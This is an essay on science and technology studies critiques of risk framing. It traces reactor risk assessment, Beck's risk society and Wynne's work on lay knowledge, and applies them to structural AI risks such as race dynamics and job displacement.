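# Science and technology studies critiques of risk framing, applied to structural AI risk

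## How risk became the language for disputes about technology, 1969–1985

Science and technology studies (STS) examines how societies make, trust and use scientific knowledge and technology. Since the 1980s, many STS scholars have criticised the habit of treating a public dispute about a technology as a question of risk, meaning how likely the technology is to do harm and how bad the harm would be. They argue that this habit excludes, without debate, other questions the public may want to raise: what the technology is for, who controls it, who gains and who loses. Researchers and governments now discuss advanced AI in much the same language of risk.

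A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as a reactor core or a toxic chemical. Risk, in the technical sense, is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, and experts estimate both in a risk assessment. Framing is the earlier choice of what a problem is about, and it determines what counts as relevant evidence and as a solution. Failure rates and better valves are useful to people who frame a proposed power station as a safety problem, but of little use to people who frame it as a question about who should own the electricity supply.

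Many STS scholars hold some version of constructivism, the view that social choices shape accepted knowledge and technology, and that both could have turned out differently. If so, it matters who makes those choices, so constructivists ask what they call upstream questions, which concern who drives an innovation, for what purpose and for whose benefit, rather than its later effects. In *Technologies of Humility*, Jasanoff (2003) asked whether societies must evaluate a technology's aims as well as its consequences.

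Structural AI risk is harm that AI causes through incentives, competition and institutions, and that changing one person or system could not prevent. The usual examples are race dynamics, in which competition pushes firms or states to develop AI faster or less carefully than each would choose alone, and displacement, in which AI replaces human workers or takes over human roles in institutions.

### Starr's comparison of risks, 1969

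Engineers calculated failure rates long before 1969, but they had no agreed way to decide how safe was safe enough. That year Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed a method in the journal *Science*. He reasoned that the risks a society already tolerates show what it will accept, so accident statistics for old technologies can indicate how much danger the public will bear from a new one. Starr estimated the chance of death per hour of exposure for a range of activities, compared it with a rough money value of the benefit, and separated voluntary activities, such as skiing, from involuntary exposures, such as living near a power station. By these estimates, the public accepted voluntary risks roughly a thousand times greater than involuntary ones, and accepted more risk where the benefit was larger. Starr counted only deaths, and regarded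 the exercise as the first phase of a fuller accounting.

The revealed-preference method treats tolerating a risk as consenting to it. Otway and Cohen (1975) noted in *Revealed Preferences* that analysts can also survey people about which risks they accept. The answers may differ from the statistics. People may live beside a dangerous plant because they think the jobs are worth the risk or because they cannot afford to move, and the death rate is the same either way.

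### The Reactor Safety Study, 1975

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both regulated and promoted nuclear power, which made a 1957 estimate from its Brookhaven laboratory awkward. A congressional committee working on indemnity legislation for the industry had requested the estimate, which found that a sudden loss of cooling water, combined with failure of the back-up systems, could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that the AEC relied on a poll of experts for the likelihood of such an accident. The experts put it at about one in a million per reactor per year, and the AEC conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

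By 1971 NASA and the aircraft manufacturers had a more promising method, fault-tree analysis, for calculating the probability of complicated chains of equipment failure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in January 1975, recounts this history in *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). The NRC later acknowledged that some AEC officials wanted to use fault trees to prove reactors safe by comparing meltdowns with other catastrophes. The AEC chose Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct the work. Sixty people spent three years and about four million dollars on it, and the NRC published the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400 after its report number, in October 1975.

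Rasmussen's team defined risk as the frequency of an event multiplied by the magnitude of its consequences, and illustrated this with car accidents. Americans had about 15 million road accidents in 1971, and one in 300 killed somebody, which makes about 50,000 deaths. In a population of 200 million, each person's chance of dying in a road accident that year was about 1 in 4,000. The team could not count core melts in commercial reactors the same way, because there had not been any.

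The team therefore broke down an event that nobody had seen into smaller events that people had seen. An event tree starts with a mishap such as a burst pipe and branches forward at each safety system, depending on whether that system works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and branches backward through its possible causes to parts such as pumps and switches whose failure rates are on record.

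If either of two faults is enough to bring a system down, the analyst adds their probabilities. Reactor safety systems need alternating current for energy and direct current for their controls, so if each supply has a 0.001 chance of failing, the systems have about a 0.002 chance of losing power. If both faults must happen to bring the system down, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. For example, alternating current is lost only if the outside grid and the plant's own diesel generators both fail.

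One sequence from the study shows how this ends in a yearly chance of a melted core. Records suggested that a plant would lose grid power, and so have to shut down, about 0.2 times a year. A reactor goes on producing heat after shutdown, and an auxiliary system must pump in water to carry the heat away. The fault tree gave that system a failure probability of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. Operators then had about an hour to get grid power back, and on past experience they would miss that deadline 0.2 of the time. The product is the answer:

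0.2 × (1.5 × 10⁻⁴) × 0.2 = 6 × 10⁻⁶ per year, or about one in 170,000.

With the grid working, the pump system fails only about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the time, nearly four times less often than when the grid is down. Some of its pumps draw on the diesel generators when the grid goes down, and this plant shared one of those generators with the reactor next door. Engineers call such weaknesses common-mode failures. An analyst who misses one and multiplies the probabilities as though the faults were independent will get a number that is far too small. Rasmussen's team knew this well, since earlier estimates for engineered systems had been so low that they contradicted ordinary experience.

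The team screened thousands of accident sequences at two plants, added up the probabilities of the ones that mattered, and estimated about one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. For the hundred reactors the country expected to have by about 1980, that meant a one in 200 chance of a melt each year. The team estimated that most melts would kill nobody, and that the chance of an accident with a thousand or more early deaths among a hundred reactors was one in a million per year. The executive summary compared this with the chance that a meteor would hit an American population centre and kill as many people.

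### "Real" and "perceived" risk

Numbers like these let supporters of nuclear power describe their opponents as mistaken about risk. If reactors were about as dangerous as meteors, that was the obvious explanation for public opposition. Rasmussen's team compared two imaginary hazards, one that kills a single person every year and another that kills 10,000 people once in 10,000 years. Both average one death a year, yet society tolerates the first more readily. The team suggested that this might be largely because people think any possible disaster is likely. This account treats what experts calculate as the real risk and what everyone else believes as perceived risk. The British sociologist Brian Wynne later objected that the phrase "perceived risk" presumes that the public is arguing about the quantity the experts calculate.

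The team's explanation was a guess, and another explanation is at least as plausible. Someone may accept every figure in the comparison and still think it worse to lose a whole town than the same number of people one at a time.

### The Lewis review and the regulator's response

Critics disputed the calculations in Rasmussen's study, and Congressman Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, wrote to the NRC with misgivings, mainly about the executive summary. In July 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis, including past critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, concluded that they could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that Rasmussen's team had greatly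 understated the margin of error. The team had allowed for a factor of five, which the reviewers thought too small, though they declined to propose another figure.

Their most striking example concerns control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they enter the core. The team needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. One rod fails about once in 10,000 tries. If rods fail independently, the chance that three fail is (10⁻⁴)³, or 10⁻¹². If one failure in a hundred causes all the other rods to fail, the chance is 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁶. The team had little evidence of where the true value lay in this enormous range, so it took the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two numbers, and got 10⁻⁹. "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind," wrote Lewis and colleagues, who pointed out that an ordinary average gives roughly 10⁻⁶, hundreds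 of times higher, and that there was no particular reason to prefer one to the other.

The reviewers judged fault trees and event trees sound and urged the NRC to use them more, especially to find out which accident sequences matter most. In a footnote, one reviewer, Frank von Hippel of Princeton, questioned whether anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience. The largest commercial reactors had run for some 300 reactor-years, which provided little evidence about an event that the team expected once in 20,000 reactor-years.

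In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, analysts at Science Applications, Inc., disagreed with the reviewers about the direction of the study's error. They argued that the study's average was most likely too high by a factor of 12, so reactors were safer than Rasmussen had reported. They also estimated that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13. The firm had helped to quantify the study's fault trees and was hardly neutral, though its finding on the error bars counts against its own work.

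The review also weakened the distinction between real and perceived risk. Lewis and colleagues called a probability "objective" only if it had been measured in repeated trials, and the figures for large reactor accidents had not been. They still defended expert judgment, observing that racing odds are subjective probabilities and match the results remarkably well over the long run. But the people who set racing odds see thousands of races. When nobody has seen the event, the "real" risk is also an opinion, though a far better informed one than the public's. The reviewers wanted the value judgments in that opinion made explicit.

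On 18 January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, sent Congress the Commission's answer (Hendrie 1979). The Commissioners withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said they did not regard the study's estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. They also supported using probabilistic risk assessment, the general name for this family of methods, more widely in regulation. Staff could use the study's numbers to compare designs if they took the criticisms into account, but could not base any regulatory decision mainly on those numbers.

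Ten weeks later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The accident began with a pump fault and worsened when a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. Rasmussen's team had listed small leaks, unplanned shutdowns and human error among the important contributors to risk, and the Lewis group had complained that the NRC was neglecting them. By the NRC's account, the accident therefore rescued the study. The NRC says probabilistic risk assessment now plays a major role in American reactor regulation.

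The vocabulary of risk spread well beyond reactors. In July 1979, House and Senate subcommittees held joint hearings, published as *Risk/Benefit Analysis in the Legislative Process* (U.S. Congress, 1980). In 1982, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria published a volume on risk that included a contribution by Starr and a paper on the "socio-political functions" of risk assessment (IIASA, 1982).

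### What the number left out

Neither Rasmussen's team nor the Lewis group thought a probability could settle the nuclear question. Rasmussen's team made no judgment on whether the risks were acceptable and left that to "a broader segment of society". The Lewis group wrote that the place of nuclear power in the country's energy supply depended at least as much on weapons proliferation, waste and the alternatives as on accidents.

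The narrowing in these documents is less obvious. Many people asked Rasmussen's team to cover sabotage. The team could not do so completely because it found no convincing way to estimate the probability of an attack, so it left sabotage out of the total. It thought plants would be hard to sabotage, and it may have been right. The team's headline graphs counted only people who would die soon after an accident, but it labeled these deaths "fatalities" even though reviewers repeatedly asked for "early fatalities". A later table gives 170 latent cancers a year after a one-in-a-million accident, which comes to several thousand over a few decades.

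Rasmussen's team did not specify who should make the broader judgment or how. The Lewis group complained that "social commentary" had corrupted the technical review and advised the NRC to keep the two apart from the beginning. This was sensible advice for getting a calculation right, but it meant that citizens could not use the review to ask whether the country needed the electricity, and nobody could say where they should ask it instead.

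AI is a harder case for risk analysis than a reactor. Engineers can count how often a reactor's pumps and valves fail, but a race between AI companies or the disappearance of an occupation has no such parts. Both result from people's decisions, which others might contest. When researchers and officials describe these developments as hazards with probabilities, which questions stay open to debate and which are left out?

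## Beck's risk society and organised irresponsibility, 1986–1999

Rasmussen's team never said who should decide whether the risks of nuclear power were acceptable. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck thought such gaps were typical. He argued that modern societies produce dangers for which none of their institutions has to answer. Beck published the argument in German in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl reactor explosion, and in English as *Risk Society* in 1992.

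In the book's opening chapter, *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution* (1986), Beck argued that while most people were poor, politics centred on who got food, housing and income, and people put up with the side effects of industry because hunger was worse. He thought this bargain was breaking down in the welfare states of the West. Productivity and social protection had eased material need, but the same industrial growth had created dangers on a new scale. Societies that had fought over goods now also had to fight over "bads", such as pollution and fallout, which everybody tries to avoid, deny or push onto somebody else. Beck dated the start of this change in West Germany to the early 1970s and thought it far from complete.

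People cannot perceive most of the new dangers, such as radiation and pesticide residues. Earlier hazards were often easy to smell, and sailors who fell into the Thames in the early nineteenth century reportedly choked on the fumes before they could drown. Beck's example of a new danger is a woman in a Munich suburb nursing her three-month-old son. A laboratory can find pesticide in her milk, but the finding becomes a risk of industrial society only when somebody connects it with the firms that made the chemical and the farmers who used it. That connection is an inference, and the firms can dispute it. People therefore depend on scientists, lawyers and journalists to say what is dangerous, which gives those professions power.

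Beck called the last step reflexive modernisation. "Reflexive" means that modernisation has become its own problem, not that people have grown more thoughtful. The dangers come from the successes of science and industry, and the laboratories, ministries and companies that must control them also helped to produce them. In *La política de la sociedad de riesgo*, a late-1990s essay prompted by BSE, the British cattle disease that killed people who had eaten infected beef, Beck added that testing no longer comes before use. Engineers have to build a reactor to learn how it behaves, and growers have to plant an engineered crop before anyone can test the theory behind it. The testing therefore takes place in society, with nobody in charge of it.

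### Who has to prove harm

Beck coined "relations of definition" for the rules and institutions that settle what counts as a danger. The term echoes Marx's "relations of production", which concern above all who owns the factories and who has to work in them. Beck described relations of definition through four questions, which he repeated a decade later in *World at Risk*, a lecture he gave in Seoul. Who decides whether a product is harmful: its makers, those who profit from it, those it may injure or a public agency? What knowledge about causes counts, and who can demand information from whom? How much proof is enough when all the evidence is probabilistic? And who decides on compensation and precautions?

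Beck thought that rich countries still answered these questions with nineteenth-century rules. A factory accident then involved a machine, an injured worker and an employer, so a court could find the cause and an insurer could pay. It is much harder to establish who is responsible for a dying forest. While people blamed bark beetles or a careless forestry office, industry had nothing to explain. Once they blamed industrial emissions, they had to ask whose, and car makers, power stations and neighbouring countries could all blame one another. If the law makes the victim prove which firm did the damage, in practice no firm pays.

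Beck's plainest illustration of organised irresponsibility is contaminated soil. Farmers spread the chemicals, but European farm policy pushed them into overproduction. Chemical companies made the products, which the authorities licensed on scientific advice. Politicians could have banned the products but did not farm the land themselves. "Everyone is cause and effect, and thus non-cause," Beck wrote. In *Critical Theory of World Risk Society* he explained that science, business and politics each hold some of the responsibility, but the division of labour lets each of them claim competence and escape blame.

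Companies decide where to invest and how to apply a technology. In the BSE essay, Beck complained that members of parliament mostly learn about new technologies from the media and seldom vote on them. When something goes wrong, the public blames politicians for decisions they never made. Beck wanted public debate before the crucial investments, and he wanted to move the burden of proof so that polluters would have to prove their technologies safe as well as pay for damage. But if nobody can know the long-term effects of a new technology, its makers cannot prove it safe any more than its victims can prove it harmful. Moving the burden changes who loses from ignorance, which may well be fairer, but somebody still has to decide how much ignorance to accept.

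### Political, but not unreal

In his 2006 London lecture *Living in the world risk society*, Beck repeated his old objection that risk does not reduce to probability multiplied by harm. His reasons mostly concern what analysts decide before they calculate. West Germany's expert council on the environment reported in 1985 that the population's exposure to lead was not dangerous on average. Beck replied that if two men have two apples and one man eats both, they have eaten one each on average. The council did mention that children near industrial plants sometimes had dangerous levels. But it broke its figures down by region and age, never by income or occupation, so it could not tell whether some groups were in danger. Safety limits for single substances have a similar flaw, because people take in all the substances together. Reactor safety studies also leave out how long a decision binds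 later generations.

Beck also shared the view of many opponents of nuclear power that any probability is too high when one accident means annihilation. That is too strong as a rule for decisions, because other ways of making electricity have their own dangers, and someone choosing between two dangers needs to know which is more likely. Beck himself noticed that dramatic talk about the climate makes nuclear power look less risky.

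The dangers are still real, since pesticides harm people whether or not anybody measures them. For Beck, a catastrophe is an event, while a risk is the anticipation of one, which people put together from measurements, theories and ideas about how they wish to live. An anticipation can have effects even if it turns out to be wrong. He observed in 1986 that mathematical forecasts of the labour market were already changing what people chose to study. In the BSE essay he warned that business could exploit such anticipation better than environmentalists. Companies point to the threat of global competition, and voters give up social security and union power to survive it. Companies could use forecasts of job loss from AI in the same way.

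Beck was less careful in his 2006 lecture, where he called it irrelevant whether the world is in fact safer than other worlds, since people who expect a disaster feel compelled to act either way. This is often right as a description of politics, but it gives a government no reason to prefer a well-founded fear to a baseless one.

Beck thought that arguments about risk could widen political debate as well as narrow it. Once people attribute dying forests to industry, they start to argue in public about product planning and factory equipment, which companies had treated as their own business. He wrote that the old question "how do we wish to live?" lies underneath the figures. He argued that debate narrows when experts treat the definition of danger as theirs alone.

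The British sociologist Brian Wynne objected in a 1996 essay, *May the Sheep Safely Graze?*, that Beck still let experts define the danger. In Beck's account, the public trusts science until the experts contradict one another, and then borrows its criticisms from the dissenting experts. Wynne, who had interviewed Cumbrian sheep farmers about fallout from Chernobyl, held that ordinary people had never trusted science so simply and had relevant knowledge of their own. Beck's first chapter offers good evidence for the charge, since he wrote there that without scientific arguments public criticism cannot even perceive its object. But he also wrote in that chapter that "There is no expert on risk", and he later cited Wynne's essay for the point that affected groups define risks very differently. Beck's claim holds for caesium in grass, which farmers cannot see. His model fits job displacement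 poorly, since translators can tell without scientific help that their clients have switched to software.

### Does smog reach everybody?

Beck's most quoted line is "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic". He accepted that risks had long collected at the bottom of society and wealth at the top. Unskilled workers ran a higher risk of unemployment, and cheap housing stood closest to the factories. But rich and poor share a water supply, and pollution eventually reaches the people who profit from it. Intensive farming exhausts the farmer's own soil, and land near a new power station loses value. Beck called this the boomerang effect and concluded that risk positions are not class positions.

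Many sociologists disagreed. Hilary Rose told a conference in Cardiff in March 1996 that the idea of a risk society assumed the wealth and security of post-war Germany, and that Britain could not afford to be one. Beck often pointed out that the beef crisis broke soon afterwards, but the crisis showed only that Britain had such dangers, not that Britons shared them equally. Mythen (2005), in *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?*, asked whether the risk society makes danger more democratic.

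Dean Curran's *Risk society and the distribution of bads* (2013) gave the objection a mechanism. Curran took Beck to mean that an egalitarian distribution of risk would replace the hierarchy of class. He instead charted who can afford to live in less exposed places and who has little choice. As dangers multiply, money buys more safety, so class can matter more in a risk society than it did before. Curran's summary of Beck is a little unfair, since Beck granted in his 1986 chapter that class still governs some of the central risks, but the mechanism is sound.

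Beck's reply accepted much of this. He credited Curran with making the analysis of class and risk more radical through the idea of "risk-class", but thought class was too soft a category for inequalities on a world scale. He had already moved in this direction in his Seoul lecture, where he called risk and social inequality two sides of the same coin and said that decision-makers often export danger to poor countries or to people not yet born. A year after the lecture, he described climate change as both hierarchical and democratic, because it deepens existing inequalities but affects everyone if it becomes severe enough. The subtitle of Curran's later article, *Beck's creative challenge to class analysis* (2018), describes this path as "from the rejection of class to the discovery of risk-class". Curran has since extended the argument to the 2008 financial crisis. Vincent (2017), in a *Book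 review*, found the case for class rigorous but wanted more on race and gender.

Beck's first position is especially weak on job displacement. He saw no class conflict in risk because, he wrote, people who suffer from a risk are badly off but deprive the unaffected of nothing. When a company replaces its staff with AI, however, its owners save the wages that the workers lose. An AI disaster that killed everyone would be democratic in Beck's sense, but a lay-off is an ordinary conflict over who gets the money, and calling it a risk makes the conflict harder to see.

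### What insurers will cover

Beck took private insurers' refusal to cover some dangers as a practical sign that those dangers could no longer be calculated. Nuclear plants, he wrote, were neither privately insured nor insurable. But American reactors did have some private insurance. Under the indemnity law that Congress passed in 1957, private insurers jointly covered a large reactor for $60 million, less than one per cent of the worst loss that the Brookhaven laboratory had just estimated. The government promised up to $500 million more, and the law capped liability at the total.

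Terrorism gave sociologists a better test of Beck's claims about what insurers can cover. Ericson and Doyle (2004), in *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism*, reported findings that challenge many of these claims. They also found the insurance system fragile. Windfall profits and ruinous losses were both possible, and insurers' judgments about this uncertainty created shortages of cover and new kinds of exclusion.

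Chicago's O'Hare airport shows how abruptly this can happen. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, it paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism cover. Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan (2005) report in *Terrorism Insurance 2005* that insurers afterwards offered only $150 million, for $6.9 million a year, about 276 times as much per dollar of cover. In October 2001 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, asked every American state for permission to exclude terrorism. Cover became widely available again after Congress agreed in 2002 to bear part of the losses from future attacks. Even then, insurers generally refused to cover chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, according to Global Finance's *Terrorism Insurance / Holes in the Safety Net*.

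Financiers have also found ways to extend the limits of insurance. In *Catastrophe risk*, Bougen (2003) traced new methods of financing disasters to both the fear that disasters are uninsurable and the ingenuity of capitalists who hope to profit from them. Investors in a catastrophe bond, for example, collect interest but lose their capital if a specified disaster happens. Where insurance stops depends on the price, the law and how much of the loss a government will cover. That counts against Beck's test, though it fits his larger claim that risk is political. By 2009 he wrote, more cautiously, that modern threats are uninsurable "in their ultimate effects".

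Insurers have treated AI much as they treated terrorism. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude liabilities connected with AI, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion. The Insurance Services Office, part of the data firm Verisk, wrote optional clauses for January 2026 that remove generative AI from general liability policies. Insurers have reason to worry, because thousands of businesses rely on the same few models and one flaw could produce thousands of claims at once, much like the common-mode failures in Rasmussen's reactors. Some underwriters at Lloyd's of London, however, began in 2025 to sell cover, through the start-up Armilla, against AI tools that perform worse than their sellers promised.

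AI is partly insurable by Beck's test, but the test barely applies to structural risk. Liability insurance pays when the law makes somebody owe damages, and nobody owes damages for an AI race. Job displacement is different because unemployment insurance already exists, and Beck named it as a classic success of industrial society in managing risk. Unemployment insurance works when a modest share of workers lose their jobs at any one time and most of them find others. Beck thought it made no sense to insure against a global recession. Whether AI displacement is more like ordinary unemployment or a global recession depends on how fast it comes and how many people it affects, and somebody has to estimate both.

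### Stilgoe on AI

Jack Stilgoe, an STS scholar at University College London, used Beck's phrase in the title of a September 2024 lecture at York, "The organised irresponsibility of artificial intelligence". Jennifer Chubb reports in the University of York's *Responsible AI is not an answer but a question* (2024) that Stilgoe treated deepfakes, copyright, blame and other worries about AI as symptoms of one system, in which a few companies hold the power and accountability is missing. He was also wary of "responsible AI", which he thought the technology industry could use as a sales pitch.

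His main case was Uber's self-driving car. In March 2018 one of the company's test vehicles killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety operator had been looking at a phone. They also criticised Uber's safety procedures, its supervision of operators, and the state's weak oversight of testing. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, but prosecutors charged only the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The criminal case fits Beck's complaint that industry produces dangers which the legal system then treats as the responsibility of individuals. The settlement and the investigation fit it less well, since both put part of the responsibility on the company.

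Chubb calls organised irresponsibility a deliberate arrangement, which is a stronger claim than Beck's. The farmers and chemical companies in Beck's example escaped blame because the work was divided among so many of them, not because they planned to. In the conference abstract *Global risks and the organised irresponsibility of artificial intelligence*, Stilgoe writes that people are imagining AI's risks "in ways that serve the interests of a technoscientific elite". The Uber case shows that an arrangement can serve a company's interests, but not that anybody designed it to. Galantino, an Italian sociologist, describes how this can happen without anyone planning it. When officials present decisions about global risks as technical and value-free, they also take responsibility for those decisions out of politics.

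Beck's closest parallel to an AI race is the financial market. In 2009 he described it as a new form of organised irresponsibility, because competition dominates it so thoroughly that no participant can change the direction of the money. People who worry about race dynamics say something similar about AI companies, each of which can reply that its rivals would carry on without it. But currency markets have vast numbers of traders, whereas a handful of identifiable companies and governments lead in AI. They would be much easier to hold accountable than Beck's farmers. A law could settle his four questions for them by fixing who must show that a system is safe, what information they must disclose, how much evidence is enough and who pays for the damage. It would still not address Stilgoe's point at York that companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence, often without working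 out whether anyone needs it or what it is for.

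## Wynne on public concerns recast as risk, 1980s–2006

People were asking about the purpose of nuclear power stations and engineered crops long before Stilgoe asked about the purpose of artificial general intelligence. Brian Wynne has spent much of his career studying how officials responded. His central claim is that institutions assume from the start that a dispute about a technology is a dispute about risk. When people object, officials compare the objections with expert risk estimates, conclude that the public has misjudged the danger and try to correct the public's view. They therefore don't find out when people are concerned about something other than risk.

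Wynne (2006), in *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science*, traced the habit of recasting public concerns as risk to the nuclear disputes of the 1970s. Scientists defined the risk of a nuclear plant as the chance that its routine emissions would kill somebody, and pointed out that driving a car was more dangerous. Opponents also worried about nuclear weapons, long-lived waste, uranium mining, civil liberties and how many more plants would follow. The comparison with driving did not address these other concerns, yet officials assumed that people who raised them were exaggerating the danger of radiation.

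Wynne argues that officials misread many objections and, more ambitiously, that this misreading, rather than the public's ignorance, causes much of the mistrust officials complain about.

Wynne began as a materials scientist at Cambridge and moved into the study of science at Edinburgh in 1971. In *Strife of Brian* (2013), an interview by Antonsen and Nilsen, he recalled an early case of a political choice that looked like a calculation. In the early 1980s he worked at IIASA, an international institute in Austria, where the energy group had built computer models with thousands of variables. The group argued that the world needed nuclear power, at a rate of roughly one new station every two days for fifty years. In 1984, Wynne and Bill Keepin, a former modeller from the group, published their finding that the results followed so directly from the chosen inputs that anyone could get them with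 a pocket calculator. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who had championed the study, sent their paper to colleagues to look for mistakes and told Wynne that he could find none. The modellers may well have believed in nuclear expansion, but they had built it into their assumptions, so critics had to find it in the model before they could argue about it.

### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) describes what happened when government scientists advised hill farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after the Chernobyl accident. Wynne and his colleagues Peter and Jean Williams carried out more than 50 interviews, each one to two hours long, with farmers, farmers' wives, ministry officials, scientists and others. They went back to several people to see whether their beliefs had changed, and attended public meetings and markets.

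In May 1986 thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto the British uplands. Scientists and politicians at first called the effects negligible, but on 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in several areas, including Cumbria. Officials said the ban would last about three weeks, which farmers could live with because few hill lambs are ready for sale before late August. After three weeks the government extended the ban indefinitely. It then covered more than four thousand British farms. In Cumbria the number of restricted farms fell from about 500 to 150 within three months, but those 150 were still restricted when Wynne published his article six years later. The government lifted the last controls in 2012.

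A hill farm has little valley grass and must sell its lambs before they eat it all. The government therefore let farmers sell contaminated lambs if they marked them to prevent slaughter until the caesium had gone down. The price of marked lambs collapsed, and many lowland farmers bought them, waited and sold them at a large profit. Government scientists meanwhile advised the hill farmers to keep their lambs, because they still expected the contamination to fall soon. Farmers who took this advice were left with too many sheep, and they lost their compensation because they had not sold within the prescribed period.

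The forecast failed because it assumed the wrong kind of soil. Scientists had studied caesium in alkaline clay, which binds it so that plants cannot take it up. They therefore expected lambs to eat contaminated grass once, after which the new grass would be clean. But the Cumbrian fells, the high open hills where the sheep graze, have acid peat, in which caesium stays mobile, so roots kept taking it up and sheep kept eating it. Scientists had previously studied peaty soil only for physical properties such as erosion, and they took about two years to understand the mistake. Some ecologists told the interviewers that they had known better in 1986 and had warned the government then.

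Advisers also ignored what the farmers knew. They told farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley pasture, but one farmer said this would turn the pasture to desert within days and ruin the next year's breeding. After one official mentioned straw as feed, a farmer told the interviewers, "I've never heard of a sheep that would even look at straw as fodder." To test whether bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would help, scientists spread it on fenced plots and kept sheep there. Farmers warned that sheep used to open fells would lose condition behind fences and spoil the experiment. The sheep did lose weight, and the scientists quietly gave up. They suggested in print that the bentonite might have caused the weight loss, so the farmers' explanation is likely but not certain.

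The farmers and the scientists also disagreed about where the caesium came from. Many farmers suspected Sellafield, the huge nuclear reprocessing plant beside the crescent of 150 farms. The scientists blamed Chernobyl because of the ratio between two forms of caesium. Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so old fallout contains little of it. A typical Sellafield sample would show about ten parts of caesium-137 to one of caesium-134, and a fresh Chernobyl sample about two to one. The scientists presented this difference as a clear-cut fingerprint. Officials later admitted that only about half of the caesium was from Chernobyl and that the rest came from other sources, including weapons tests and a 1957 reactor fire at the Sellafield site.

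When the interviewers asked farmers why they doubted the scientists, many talked about the 1957 fire, which the interviewers did not at first recognise as an answer. The authorities had kept much about the fire secret, and the farmers saw no reason to believe the same institutions now. Two confident forecasts had also just failed without anyone admitting a mistake. Some farmers had watched officials test sheep for radioactivity. On one farm, 13 or 14 sheep failed the first test, but only three of them failed a second. Farmers live with uncertainty about weather and prices, and they found the scientists less credible for sounding so certain. A farmers' union representative said, "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!"

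Wynne listed seven criteria by which laypeople judge experts, including whether their predictions come true, whether they admit errors and whom they work for. These are sensible tests for anyone who cannot check the science directly. But they are imperfect, because an institution that lied in 1957 can still be right about an isotope ratio in 1986.

The study is strong evidence that the farmers had reasons for their distrust and that useful knowledge went to waste. Harry Collins and Robert Evans later disputed what it implies about who counts as an expert. The study is weaker evidence that a risk framing hides questions about purpose. Farmers and scientists largely agreed that the dispute was about how long the contamination would last and where it came from, which are both questions of fact. Few farmers in the study asked whether Britain should have nuclear power. Many had relatives or neighbours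 who worked at Sellafield, which was partly why they refused to voice their suspicions to the media.

### Risk, uncertainty, ignorance and indeterminacy

No margin of error would have revealed how the caesium forecast was wrong. In the same year, Wynne's *Uncertainty and environmental learning* (1992) separated four conditions that officials tend to lump together as risk. He restated them in *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding, and Practising, the Precautionary Principle* (2019), a set of slides for a conference on precaution.

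In Wynne's narrow sense, risk means that analysts know both what can go wrong and how probable it is, as with the road deaths in Rasmussen's study. Uncertainty means that they know what can go wrong but not how probable it is, as with the joint failure of three control rods in the same study.

Ignorance means that analysts do not know what can go wrong, and so do not know what to ask. Wynne's example is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Regulators approved them in the 1960s after a risk assessment. The assessors did not know that the gases would drift into the stratosphere or how they would react there, and nobody can put a probability on a reaction that nobody has thought of. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy ozone. Their warning partly replaced ignorance with uncertainty, meaning a recognised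 danger of unknown size. In 1985 British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

Indeterminacy means that a piece of knowledge holds only under certain conditions, which people have forgotten or cannot control. The caesium model, for example, was right about clay, but the scientists mistakenly treated it as a model of soil in general. They also did not know how caesium behaved in peat, so indeterminacy is hard to separate from ignorance here.

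Even ordinary uncertainty involves unstated choices. Wynne (2025), in *How Has Science come to be Recognised and Institutionalised*, cites a 2006 meeting of a British advisory committee on toxicology. A member said that the committee had a particular responsibility to avoid false positives, or calling a harmless substance dangerous. Nobody replied that missing a real danger mattered as much. Which mistake is worse depends on whether one makes the substance or is exposed to it. Andy Stirling, a policy scholar at Sussex who developed Wynne's distinctions, argues that technical language can give the impression that precise probabilities suit every environmental problem.

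At a public meeting in London in 2001, a member of a government commission on biotechnology asked the chair of the committee that assessed releases of genetically modified (GM) organisms whether it was reasonable for people to worry about unknown unknowns. The chair asked which unknowns. When told that nobody could specify them in advance, the chair refused to consider "imaginings from some fevered brow". Wynne quotes the exchange as proof that some senior scientists do not understand their own ignorance.

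The chair had a point. Any new product might have effects that nobody has thought of, and so might any alternative, so a regulator who treated this as a reason to refuse would refuse everything. Wynne replies that regulators can still identify conditions that make surprises more likely. The faster companies turn immature science into products, the more surprises there will be. He also recommends keeping several technologies in use, so that society has something to fall back on, and comparing each innovation with other ways of meeting the same need. If a technology may do unforeseeable harm, people will reasonably want to know what benefits it brings and who gets them.

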